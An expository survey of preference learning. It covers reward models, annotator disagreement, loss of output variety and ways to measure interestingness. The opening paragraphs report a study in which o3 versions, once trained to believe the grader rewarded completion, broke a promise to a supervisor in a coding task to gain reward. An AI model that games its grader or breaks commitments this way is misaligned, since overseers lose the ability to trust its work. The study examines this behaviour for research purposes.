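A generator can exploit a preference model without representing it, because training reinforces whatever scored well. Recent language models may also learn to consider what the grader (the process that scores their outputs) rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other set reversed the two preferences.

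The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader grew during training.

The study did not involve stories or pictures. But a generator that predicts how the grader will score its outputs, and adapts them accordingly, could exploit a known weakness of preference models, such as a bias towards longer outputs, without first finding it by trial and error. Gao and colleagues did not test this because their models weren't capable of it, and they warned that their curves might no longer hold for models that were.

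## Disagreement between people and the loss of variety

Premise 6 is that averaging over people loses nothing important. A preference model gives each output one score, which can merge three things a developer may want to keep apart: noise in the judgements, stable differences in taste, and the value of variety. The first two are the sources of disagreement between judges. The value of variety belongs to a set of outputs rather than to any single one. For example, ten different story ideas can be worth more than ten copies of the best one.

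### Noise, taste and hidden ties

Suppose that judges split evenly between two stories. Every judge may be wavering, or half may always prefer the first story and half the second, or nobody may have a preference and the form forced them to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous choices between two outputs can't distinguish these cases, however many people take part. The difference matters because collecting more judgements will average out noise but won't settle a lasting disagreement about taste.

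Asking some people the same question twice measures the lasting part. For a given pair, let $m$ be a person's chance of choosing the first story minus their chance of choosing the second, and let $\tau$ be the variance of $m$ between people. Then

$$P(\text{two people disagree}) - P(\text{one person gives two different answers}) = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Suppose half the judges always choose one story and the other half always choose the other. Two random judges then disagree 50% of the time and no judge contradicts themselves, so $\tau$ is 1, its maximum. If every judge instead wavers evenly between the stories, two random judges still disagree 50% of the time, but each judge also contradicts themselves 50% of the time, so $\tau$ is 0. In that case, a "no preference" option separates judges who waver from judges who consider the stories tied.

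The formula assumes that a person's second answer depends only on their taste and not on their first answer. Someone who remembers the first answer may repeat it, which would make tastes look more stable than they are. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated judgements, where this problem doesn't arise.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

Pairwise choices don't record how strong a preference is, so the fitted score can favour an output that people value less on average. Suppose 60% of readers prefer story A by one point on a common scale of enjoyment, and 40% prefer story B by five points. On average, B is ahead by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 points. But A wins 60% of the judgements, so a Bradley-Terry model scores A higher by ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41.

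Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money.

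Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as the judge's income or the criterion the judge had in mind. They prove that with hidden context, no method can always rank outputs by their average value to people from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The ranking is correct if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output. That condition fails for the grants, which matter far more to some students than to others.

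The average may not always be the better goal, because it requires a common scale for different people's enjoyment. It also gives the most weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Willingness to pay doesn't provide a common scale, since a rich reader who would pay ten dollars may be less enthusiastic than a poor reader who would pay two.

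### The fitted score as a Borda count

With more than two outputs, the fitted score doesn't necessarily follow the majority either. If people compare randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks outputs by their average win rate, because the fit depends only on total wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this still holds with hidden context, which makes the ranking equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below it.

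Suppose 60% of readers rank three stories A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Story | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fitted score puts B first, although most readers prefer A to B. This may be a sensible compromise, since B is everyone's first or second choice. But A would win if C, which nobody ranks first, were left out of the comparisons.

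The rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences if they know how developers will use the data. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40% and A would come first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that DPO, which skips the separate preference model, also follows the Borda count, so it has the same problem.

One way to handle disagreement is to predict a distribution of scores for each output instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on pairs of chatbot answers. Judges had chosen the more helpful answer in half the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half, but the model wasn't told which criterion applied. In one version of the method, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness pairs alone, 77% when it was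 trained on the harmlessness pairs alone, and 53% when it was trained on both. The lower figure for the mixed data showed that the method had detected the hidden criterion.

They then used the low end of each distribution as the score, which penalises answers that do badly on either criterion. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour, an ordinary preference model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. The best version of the new method did so 13% of the time, and accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The low end would be a questionable score for fiction, because it favours stories that nobody dislikes over stories that some readers love.

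### Identifying groups of annotators

Developers can also fit a separate model for each group of people with similar tastes. If nobody recorded who belongs to which group, they have to infer the groups from people's choices. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that a single choice between two outputs from each person isn't enough to infer them, even with infinitely many people.

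Their proof uses two equally large groups with opposite tastes. For example, half the judges might love ornate prose while the other half dislike it just as strongly. If an ornate story beats a plain one with probability $\sigma(z)$ in the first group, it does so with probability $\sigma(-z)$ in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so across both groups the ornate story wins 50% of the time, whichever pair is compared. Judges who don't care about ornament would produce the same data.

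If each judge picks the best of three stories, one ornate, one plain and one in between, indifferent judges will choose each story a third of the time. If the two groups have Bradley-Terry scores of 3, 0 and −3 for the stories, in opposite orders, the ornate and plain stories each get about 48% of the choices and the middle one gets 5%, which distinguishes the two groups from indifferent judges. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a 2012 econometrics theorem that generalises this result, provided that each person's score is a weighted sum of known features and the outputs vary enough in those features.

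A full ranking of three outputs contains at least as much information as a choice of the best. MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* reports a related proof that two-way comparisons provide no information about correlations between preferences, but many people's rankings of three alternatives do. Alternatively, a developer can record who made each comparison and collect many varied comparisons from each person. But the number needed grows with the number of features in the model, which could be thousands for stories.

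Chidambaram and colleagues also built a method that trains one generator per group, starting with several copies of a language model. The method estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each group, based on how well each copy predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each copy, giving more weight to the annotators who probably belong to that copy's group, and repeats these two steps.

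They tested the method on simulated people with three personalities, the second the exact opposite of the first. Each person made one choice. The table gives the pairwise accuracy for each personality with the copy that suited it best.

| Training | First | Second (its opposite) | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| Groups inferred from choices between two | 52% | 55% | 65% |
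| Groups inferred from choices among three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| True groups known, with more data | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Choices among three options improved accuracy for the two opposed groups and reduced it somewhat for the third, but accuracy remained far below the level possible when the groups were known. In a second test, simulated users from four countries each answered 32 survey questions. Separate models averaged 73.5% accuracy, barely above the 73.0% of a single model. Even knowing each user's country raised the average only to 74%.

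These results are weak evidence about real readers, whose tastes may not fall into a few distinct groups. A working system would also have to find out which group a new reader belongs to, whereas the test picked the best copy for each group automatically. For teams that must release a single model, Chidambaram and colleagues propose minimising the largest loss any group suffers compared with having its own model. Their method reduced this loss from 4.1 to 3.4 in the personality test and from 3.2 to 1.7 in the country test.

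Premise 6 therefore does not hold in general. The loss may be small when most people agree, as they often do about factual errors, but their tastes in fiction differ more. A generator can also lose variety even if all its readers have the same taste.

### Typicality bias

A preference model scores outputs one at a time, so a hundred copies of the best story earn as much reward as a hundred different stories of equal quality. Raheja and Pochhi note that without a KL penalty, the generator that maximises the average score produces only its top-scoring output. The penalty preserves some variety, because the best generator under it produces two outputs with equal scores in the same ratio as the starting generator did.

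That protection weakens if people have a typicality bias, which is a tendency to prefer the more familiar of two equally good outputs. Suppose the learned score is an output's real quality $q$ plus $a$ times its log probability under the starting generator $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + a \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

With a KL penalty of weight $b$, the best generator is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + a/b}\; e^{\,q(x,y)/b}$$

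Among equally good outputs, training raises the original probabilities to the power $1 + a/b$ and rescales them to add up to 1. If two such outputs start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and $a/b = 4$, the fifth powers are 0.078 and 0.010, which rescale to 0.88 and 0.12.

A very slight bias is enough to do this. If $b$ is 0.1, then $a$ is 0.4, and the score gap between the two outputs is 0.4 × ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.16, so people choose the more familiar output 54% of the time. Few annotators would notice this tendency in themselves, and collecting more judgements would measure it more precisely without removing it.

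The evidence that people have this bias comes from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). As Skobelev, Fithian and Han summarise it in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tended to favour responses to which a language model without preference training assigned higher probability, even among responses matched on correctness. But the more probable of two correct responses may be clearer or more fluent, so part of the measured effect could be a reasonable preference for better writing. The bias may also be weaker for fiction, since Fein and colleagues noticed that popular Reddit stories often had an unexpected twist.

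Repetitive output may have causes other than typicality bias. Language models' stories are full of characters called Elara and Elias. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) cite a study that traced one such pattern, stories about Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's training data. Evidence on when models lose variety is also mixed. In studies that Skobelev and colleagues review, reinforcement learning from preferences made summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on variety in following instructions. Some families of models lost most of their variety earlier, while learning to imitate example answers.

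### The "Artificial Hivemind" and the case against it

The best-known evidence of sameness comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 100 open-ended prompts from real users to 25 language models and collected 50 responses per prompt from each. They used a separate network to turn each response into a vector, and measured the similarity of two responses by the cosine between their vectors.

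In 79% of cases, a model's responses to one prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses to different prompts scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models gave identical mottos for a social media page. For the prompt "Write a metaphor about time", Jiang and colleagues reported two main clusters of responses, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

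Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute three of the central results, starting with the claim that metaphors about time form two clusters. They had a language model record what each metaphor compared time to, using responses from 43 of the original models. A river appeared in 90% of responses, while weaving appeared in only 3% and was one of many rare comparisons. The responses are better described as one dominant idea and a long tail than as two clusters, though this hardly makes the models look more original. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, which made it an unusually favourable example for showing a lack of variety.

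Schaeffer and colleagues' second objection is more damaging. Two answers to the same prompt share a subject and usually a format, so they will look more alike than answers to different prompts. As a baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues measured the similarity between responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found 61% of same-prompt pairs above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That share is still two to three times the baseline, but the excess is far smaller than the original comparison suggested.

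Neither study includes a sample of human answers to the same prompts. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might repeat one another too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but didn't use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

The third dispute is about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues concluded from the failure of that sampling method that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that no one had shown that the method increases variety, and that rewording the prompt does increase it on the same kind of measure.

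The re-examination does not affect Jiang and colleagues' finding that model scores agree less well with average human ratings when people disagree about a response or when responses are similar in quality. They collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses and 25 judgements for each of 500 pairs. They found this pattern in all three kinds of score they compared with the human data, which came from six preference models, four prompted judges and 56 language models' own probabilities.

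Any imperfect score would show some of that drop, because correlations shrink when the comparison is limited to responses of similar quality, just as height predicts success at basketball less well among professionals than in the general population. The result therefore doesn't prove that preference models have a special weakness, but it still identifies a practical problem, because a model that gives different scores to two equally liked stories will train a generator to write only one of them.

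### Image generators trained on preference scores

The evidence is more direct for images, where researchers have compared the same generator before and after training on a preference score. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX on a later version of Wu and colleagues' Human Preference Score, using three existing training methods and one of their own. They then generated pictures for 3,200 prompts that asked for particular faces, art styles, layouts or lighting.

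| Generator | Training steps | Preference score | Similarity of faces | Range of styles | Variation in tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before training | – | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 300 | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 300 | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 20 | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.352 |
| The study's own method | 20 | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.412 |

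The two methods that raised the preference score most also lost variety on every measure. Flow-GRPO kept only a quarter of FLUX's range of styles. Chen and colleagues call this loss of variety "preference mode collapse".

Human evaluators also noticed the loss of variety. Twenty of them looked at 80 sets of pictures and chose the generator that best delivered the requested variety without repeating itself. For tone, they chose untrained FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For style, they chose FLUX 18.2% of the time and Flow-GRPO 8.6%. These prompts asked for specific differences, such as a black-and-white picture, so the trained generators were also failing to follow instructions.

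The study's own method changes the preference score before training the generator on it. Chen and colleagues noticed that the preference model overrated glossy pictures, and that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered those scores. Their method learns a similar adjustment to the prompt's vector and keeps it fixed during that training. The trained generator's pictures were slightly more varied than FLUX's on all the measures, and in a separate test of quality, evaluators chose them as the best of five 48% of the time.

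However, the two generators that collapsed had trained for 300 steps and the two that didn't had trained for 20, so stopping early may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because the study also reports that adding the correction to DanceGRPO, with its other settings unchanged, reduced the collapse.

### Models that are too varied

A generator can have too much variety. Skobelev and colleagues measured variety by the chance that two responses to the same prompt match, and divided the model's figure by the figure for people. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people do, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

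They studied fine-tuning on human answers without preference scores. Their mathematics shows that training on a limited sample can leave a model's ratio above or below 1, the human level, and small models trained on an artificial language ended up on both sides. On opinion surveys, three of the four real language models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 human answers, all four were within 10% of the human level. Training on fewer answers could move a model further from that level, and one that began near it first rose to 2.2. On programming problems, two models were more varied than people before fine-tuning, and training brought them closer to people.

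Training therefore need not cause collapse, and examples of human writing can restore variety that a model has lost. But the target in these experiments was the whole population's behaviour, including its dull answers. A developer who wants good stories has no such target for how varied the stories should be.

### Restoring variety

A developer can also reward variety directly. One way is to add a term worth $c$ times the generator's entropy, which is higher when the generator spreads its probability over more outputs. With the biased score from before, the best generator becomes

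$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,(a+b)/(b+c)}\; e^{\,q(x,y)/(b+c)}$$

Setting $c = a$ cancels the effect of typicality bias exactly, and the two equally good outputs return to 0.6 and 0.4. But the term also weakens the influence of real quality. When $a/b = 4$, it divides the exponent for quality by five, so bad outputs become more common along with unusual ones.

More selective methods are meant to avoid this. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite one, Diverse Preference Optimization, which chooses training pairs by both rarity and quality. They report that another, which trains a model to avoid specific overused phrases, suppresses about 90% of them with less than 1% loss of quality. This second method can't stop a model from repeating a plot in different words.

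Prompting for several answers requires no training. In verbalized sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed, a user asks for a set of candidates with a probability for each and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Mozo Quesada and colleagues applied it to character names in an experiment with 20 language models and 44,782 stories. The models wrote each story with blanks for the names, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities.

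This reduced the chance that two characters shared a name by 89% on average. Keeping a running count of names and avoiding the common ones brought the reduction to 95%, with the chance falling from 7.3% to 0.4%. Banning the most overused names worked less well, because the models then overused other names and produced more that no real person has. Changing a character's name leaves the story much the same, though, so these figures may not carry over to plots.

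Rewording the prompt has a smaller effect on ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the responses spread over nearly three times as many directions in the vector space. Among responses that could be classified, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and many more responses couldn't be classified. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether readers liked the new metaphors better.

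## Learning what people find interesting

Outputs can be varied and still be dull, as ten different metaphors about time might be. A developer who wants a program to keep producing new stories, pictures or ideas therefore also needs to know which of them people would find interesting.

### How interest differs from quality, difficulty and novelty

People tend to call something interesting when they expect to gain from giving it more attention. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, describe this as the feeling that a thing "holds further secrets". Interest is different from quality, since clear assembly instructions can be excellent without being interesting, while a proof with a hole in it may fascinate its readers. It is also different from difficulty, since multiplying two fifty-digit numbers by hand is hard and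 hardly anyone wants to do it. Novelty isn't enough either, because a page of random letters is almost certainly new to every reader, but few would find it interesting.

Interest also depends on what a person has already seen. A scalar preference model takes in a prompt and an output but not the reader's history, so it gives a story the same score on the fifth reading as on the first. Its scores can also become outdated. A plot twist that surprised the people who supplied the training judgements may be a cliché a year later, perhaps because generators trained on the score kept using it. To avoid this, a developer has to refit the model regularly or include the reader's history in its input.

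Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, build the history into a definition. An observer watches a sequence of outputs and tries to predict later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting output $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The sequence is learnable if seeing more of it always helps:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] \quad \text{whenever } t < t' < T$$

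It is novel if, for every $t$ and every later output $T$, there is an even later output $T'$ that is harder to predict:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A system is open-ended for that observer if its outputs are both learnable and novel. A series of aircraft designs could meet both conditions for an engineering student. A mouse couldn't learn from the designs, and an alien with far better aircraft would find nothing new in them. Static on a television screen isn't novel for long, because the viewer soon learns that every pixel is random. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels stays novel but isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

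Interest enters this definition only through $\ell$, which determines what the observer is trying to predict. Someone who watches the aircraft for their shape and someone who watches them for their fuel consumption will disagree about when the series becomes boring. We therefore still need to find out what people care about.

### Hand-written measures of interest

Most hand-written measures of interestingness come from research on programs that explore an environment or choose their own practice tasks. The simplest gives higher scores to things the program has encountered less often. But in a large space almost everything is new, so the score depends on which things the designer counts as the same. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) points out that a program can also raise a novelty score by producing many solutions that differ only superficially.

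Another measure is prediction error, under which an observation is interesting if the program predicted it badly. A program that seeks out such observations can get stuck watching television static, which stays unpredictable even though the program learns nothing from it.

Learning progress avoids that trap by measuring how fast the program is improving. The program makes no progress on static, or on a task that it has already mastered or can't yet do at all. But a household robot could go on forever learning slightly different ways to lay out the cutlery, and each one would count as progress.

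Schmidhuber's own earlier proposal, compression progress, counts the bits that an observation saves. If $L(M)$ is the length of the program's model of the world and $L(D \mid M)$ is the length of its past data when encoded with that model, an observation is interesting to the extent that learning from it reduces

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

For example, someone who notices that 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are squares can replace a long list of such numbers with a short rule. But this measure has the same practical drawback as learning progress. The program needs the score to decide what to learn from, and it can't compute the score until it has done the learning.

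Programs that propose mathematics face an extreme form of the problem because valid definitions are so easy to produce. An early system called HR made new concepts by applying fixed rules to old ones. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) rebuilt HR in a system that can start from multiplication and define divisibility. It can then define the primes as the numbers with exactly two divisors. The same steps can produce a definition of the numbers with exactly 17 divisors, which are the sixteenth powers of primes. This definition is just as valid but far less useful.

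Early systems such as HR, AM and Graffiti used hand-written heuristics to pick out promising concepts and conjectures. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) note in *A Matter of Interest* that these systems often used hundreds of heuristics, which worked at first but made the programs hard to extend to new areas.

Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write the measures instead, as short programs that score concepts. An evolutionary search kept the programs that led to the most rediscoveries from a list of well-known concepts, and extracted useful subroutines for later programs to reuse. In elementary number theory and finite fields, the evolved measures led to notably more rediscoveries than hard-coded ones did. But the method uses the list in place of people's judgements, so a program gets no credit for leading to an interesting concept that isn't on it.

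### Testing the measures on theorems

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) compared several measures with mathematicians' choices, using Mathlib, a large library of theorems with computer-checked proofs. Contributors list some theorems as the main results of a file, curators put some on lists such as "100 theorems", and some have acquired names. For each of these three signs of interest, Gangloff paired theorems with the sign with theorems from the same subfield without it, and calculated how often each measure ranked the theorem with the sign higher.

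| Score | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Height of the tree of results it builds on | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| Use by later theorems | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| Fitted combination of features | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Language model shown the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| Fitted combination plus language model | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

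Every single-feature measure was better than guessing, and the fitted combination beat them all by at least 5 points. The combination used only features available once a theorem has been proved, so a program could score theorems that nobody has used yet. Adding data on later use barely changed its accuracy. When the language model also saw the proofs, it matched the fitted combination on main results and named theorems and did better on curated lists, which Gangloff attributes to the model's knowledge of the established canon.

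This is good evidence for fitting a measure to people's choices instead of guessing a formula. The choices are only a proxy for interest, though. A contributor may list a theorem as a main result because the rest of the file leads up to it, and a theorem can get a name because people cite it often.

### QDHF: learning which outputs are different

Quality Diversity through Human Feedback, or QDHF, learns what makes outputs different in people's eyes. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, built it on an existing search method called MAP-Elites, which keeps an archive in the form of a grid. Each axis measures some characteristic, such as the size of the main object in a picture, and each cell holds the best output found so far with that combination of characteristics. If $J(x)$ is the quality of output $x$ and $C_i$ is the $i$-th of $s$ cells, the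 search tries to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{s} \max_{x \in C_i} J(x)$$

A hundred copies of the best picture fill only one cell, so they add no more to this total than a single copy.

Someone normally has to choose the axes by hand. QDHF instead learns them from similarity judgements. A person sees a reference output $x_1$ and two others, and says which of the two is more like the reference. A pretrained network turns each output into a long vector of features, and a matrix of learned weights reduces that vector to a point $z$ in two dimensions. If the person says that $x_2$ is closer to $x_1$ than $x_3$ is, training reduces the triplet loss

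$$\max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3)\big)$$

where $D$ is the distance between two points and $m$ is a fixed margin. Suppose that $m$ is 1, $z_2$ lies 0.5 from $z_1$, and $z_3$ lies 1.2 from it. The order is right, but the gap of 0.7 is smaller than the margin, so a loss of 0.3 remains. Once the gap reaches 1, the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect. (The Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, keeps rewarding a larger gap.) Because the loss depends only on distances, turning the whole map round would fit the judgements equally well, and in one experiment the learned map of a maze did come out rotated.

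The search begins with random outputs, which are mostly poor, and the differences between them may not matter among good outputs. QDHF therefore fits the map at the first step and refits it after 10%, 25% and 50% of the steps. Each fit uses a quarter of the judgements, collected on outputs from the current archive, and the search then restarts from those outputs on the new grid.

Ding and colleagues tested this first on a robot arm with ten joints and a robot in a maze. In both cases the natural measure of diversity is the position where the arm or robot ends up, so they could compare the learned measure with a hand-made one. The table shows the total quality across a grid of true positions, first for everything the search found and then for the archive it ended with.

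| Diversity measure | Arm, all found | Arm, final archive | Maze, all found | Maze, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made (true position) | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| Same method, map fitted only once | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| Best of four measures learned without feedback | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |

QDHF found nearly as much as the search that used the hand-made measure, and repeated refitting clearly helped on the arm task. However, its final archives were much less complete. In the maze, its final archive scored about half as high as the hand-made one and no higher than those of the simpler methods, so QDHF found good solutions that its own map did not separate.

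In these two tests, a program rather than a person answered the similarity questions. It measured the true distances, which is why 1,000 judgements were enough for the arm and 200 for the maze. The task was also unusually convenient because position and the learned map both had two dimensions. Nobody knows how many dimensions it would take to map the differences that readers notice between stories. However, QDHF coped well with mistakes. Even when a fifth of its answers on the arm were wrong, it still beat the map that was fitted only once.

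The third experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion. For each prompt, QDHF produced 2,000 pictures and kept up to 400. The quality score was the match between picture and prompt, as measured by CLIP. A model trained on 20,000 human similarity judgements supplied 10,000 judgements in place of people. For the prompt "an image of a bear in a national park", the learned axes corresponded roughly to the size of the bear and to how rocky or green the landscape was.

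Ding and colleagues compared QDHF's pictures with the 400 best-matching of 2,000 ordinary pictures. For 100 prompts, 50 people each looked at a sample from both sets. They preferred QDHF's pictures 58.4% of the time and the ordinary ones 31.9%, and they judged QDHF's more varied 66.7% of the time against 24.8%. This is the study's strongest result, because people made the final choice and most of them wanted the variety.

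However, people judging similarity aren't asked which differences interest them. They may notice at once that one bear faces left and another faces right without caring about it. QDHF also still needs a separate measure of quality, which didn't come from people's judgements of quality in any of the three experiments. A preference model could supply that measure, with preference judgements used for quality and similarity judgements for diversity.

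### Following one user's changing interest

A user's picks from such an archive can show what interests them at the moment. *Preference-Learning Emitters for Mixed-Initiative Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (Gallotta, Arulkumaran and Soros, 2023) does this with spaceships for the video game *Space Engineers*. The user picks a ship from the grid, and the program makes variations on it. In extra automatic rounds, a model of the user's past picks chooses which ships to vary.

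The model can be limited to the last $k$ picks, because the user's taste may change during the session. With $k = 1$ it uses only the latest pick, while a large $k$ makes it steadier but slower to adapt when the user tires of something. In an internal study, the method shortened the time to find playable and attractive ships. A study with players of the game found no significant difference from simpler methods, so it remains unclear whether tracking interest this way helps.

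### OMNI: prompting a language model

OMNI uses a language model to choose practice tasks for agents that learn by trial and error, without collecting any judgements from people. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues reasoned that people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring, so a language model trained on that text should already be able to predict it.

OMNI starts by measuring the agent's learning progress on each task. It keeps two running averages of the agent's success rate, one that responds quickly to recent attempts and one that responds slowly. It adjusts these averages to give more weight to changes at low success rates, then takes the absolute difference between them as the task's learning progress. Because the difference is absolute, a task the agent is forgetting also registers as learning progress.

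A language model then receives a description of the environment, a list of tasks the agent already does well, and some examples of how to choose. It labels each remaining task interesting or boring. If $w_i$ is the weight that task $i$ gets from its learning progress, the chance of practising it next is

$$P(i) = \frac{w_i\, m_i}{\sum_j w_j\, m_j}, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model labels it interesting} \\ 0.001 & \text{if it labels it boring} \end{cases}$$

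Suppose that 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all have the same learning progress. Labelling each task as interesting or boring would raise the share of practice the agent spends on the interesting ones from 14% to 99%. The prompt lists the tasks the agent has mastered, so the labels can change as it learns, unlike a fixed score.

The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft* in which players gather materials and make tools. The test had 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones such as collecting a certain number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. The agent counted as having learned a task if it succeeded at least 20% of the time.

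| How the agent chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress only | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 78% |

OMNI's agent even learned more of the boring tasks, although it hardly practised them. Presumably an agent that has learned to make a stone pickaxe can also collect four pieces of wood.

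The experiment doesn't test whether people would find the chosen tasks interesting. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues decided in advance which 15 tasks were interesting, and made the boring ones by adding numbers to these. When they replaced the language model's labels with their own, the agent did about equally well. The model had therefore recovered a distinction that the researchers considered obvious, and nobody else judged the tasks. The model also handled other kinds of boring tasks, such as "gather wood" when the agent could already "collect wood".

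In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, the language model GPT-4 proposed tasks for an agent to learn. The agent learned 13 tasks this way, compared with 2 when tasks were chosen by learning progress alone and none when they were chosen at random. But the other two methods took their tasks from random sequences of up to ten steps, while GPT-4 was instructed to suggest tasks the agent could learn. The difference may therefore be due more to how difficult the tasks were than to how interesting they were.

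Zhang, Lehman and colleagues expect the language model's judgement to fail too if someone trains a task generator to score well on it. They suggest correcting it with fresh human judgements, which would bring OMNI much closer to an ordinary preference model.

### Language models and people on the same maths problems

Mishra and colleagues asked 63 online participants with some college mathematics to rate ten of 18 problems each for interest and difficulty, on scales from 0 to 100. Most of the problems came from American school competitions or were variations on competition problems, and one was "What is 28 + 13?". Twelve language models rated the same problems 20 times each.

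The models' average ratings matched people's fairly well, with a squared correlation ($R^2$) between 0.48 and 0.78. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in one set of averages that the other accounts for. When the researchers split the participants into two halves, the halves' average ratings had an $R^2$ of 0.72 with each other.

A model that scores 0.78 may not be better than people at predicting what others find interesting. The split-half figure of 0.72 compares the noisy averages of two small groups, while the model's $R^2$ uses the average of everyone. If 0.72 is uncorrected, the usual adjustment for group size implies that a perfect predictor would score about 0.92. All these figures are also quite uncertain because there are only 18 problems, including at least one that everyone should find dull.

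The models were much worse at reproducing how much people disagree. For each problem, the study measured how many points the ratings would have to move, on average, to turn the model's distribution into the human one. Two halves of the participants were 9.5 points apart. Mistral 7B, a small model, came closest at 12.4, and the other eleven ranged from 15.6 to 21.9. A mixture of four models scored 9.1. The mixture therefore simulates a crowd better, but its members may vary for reasons unrelated to human taste.

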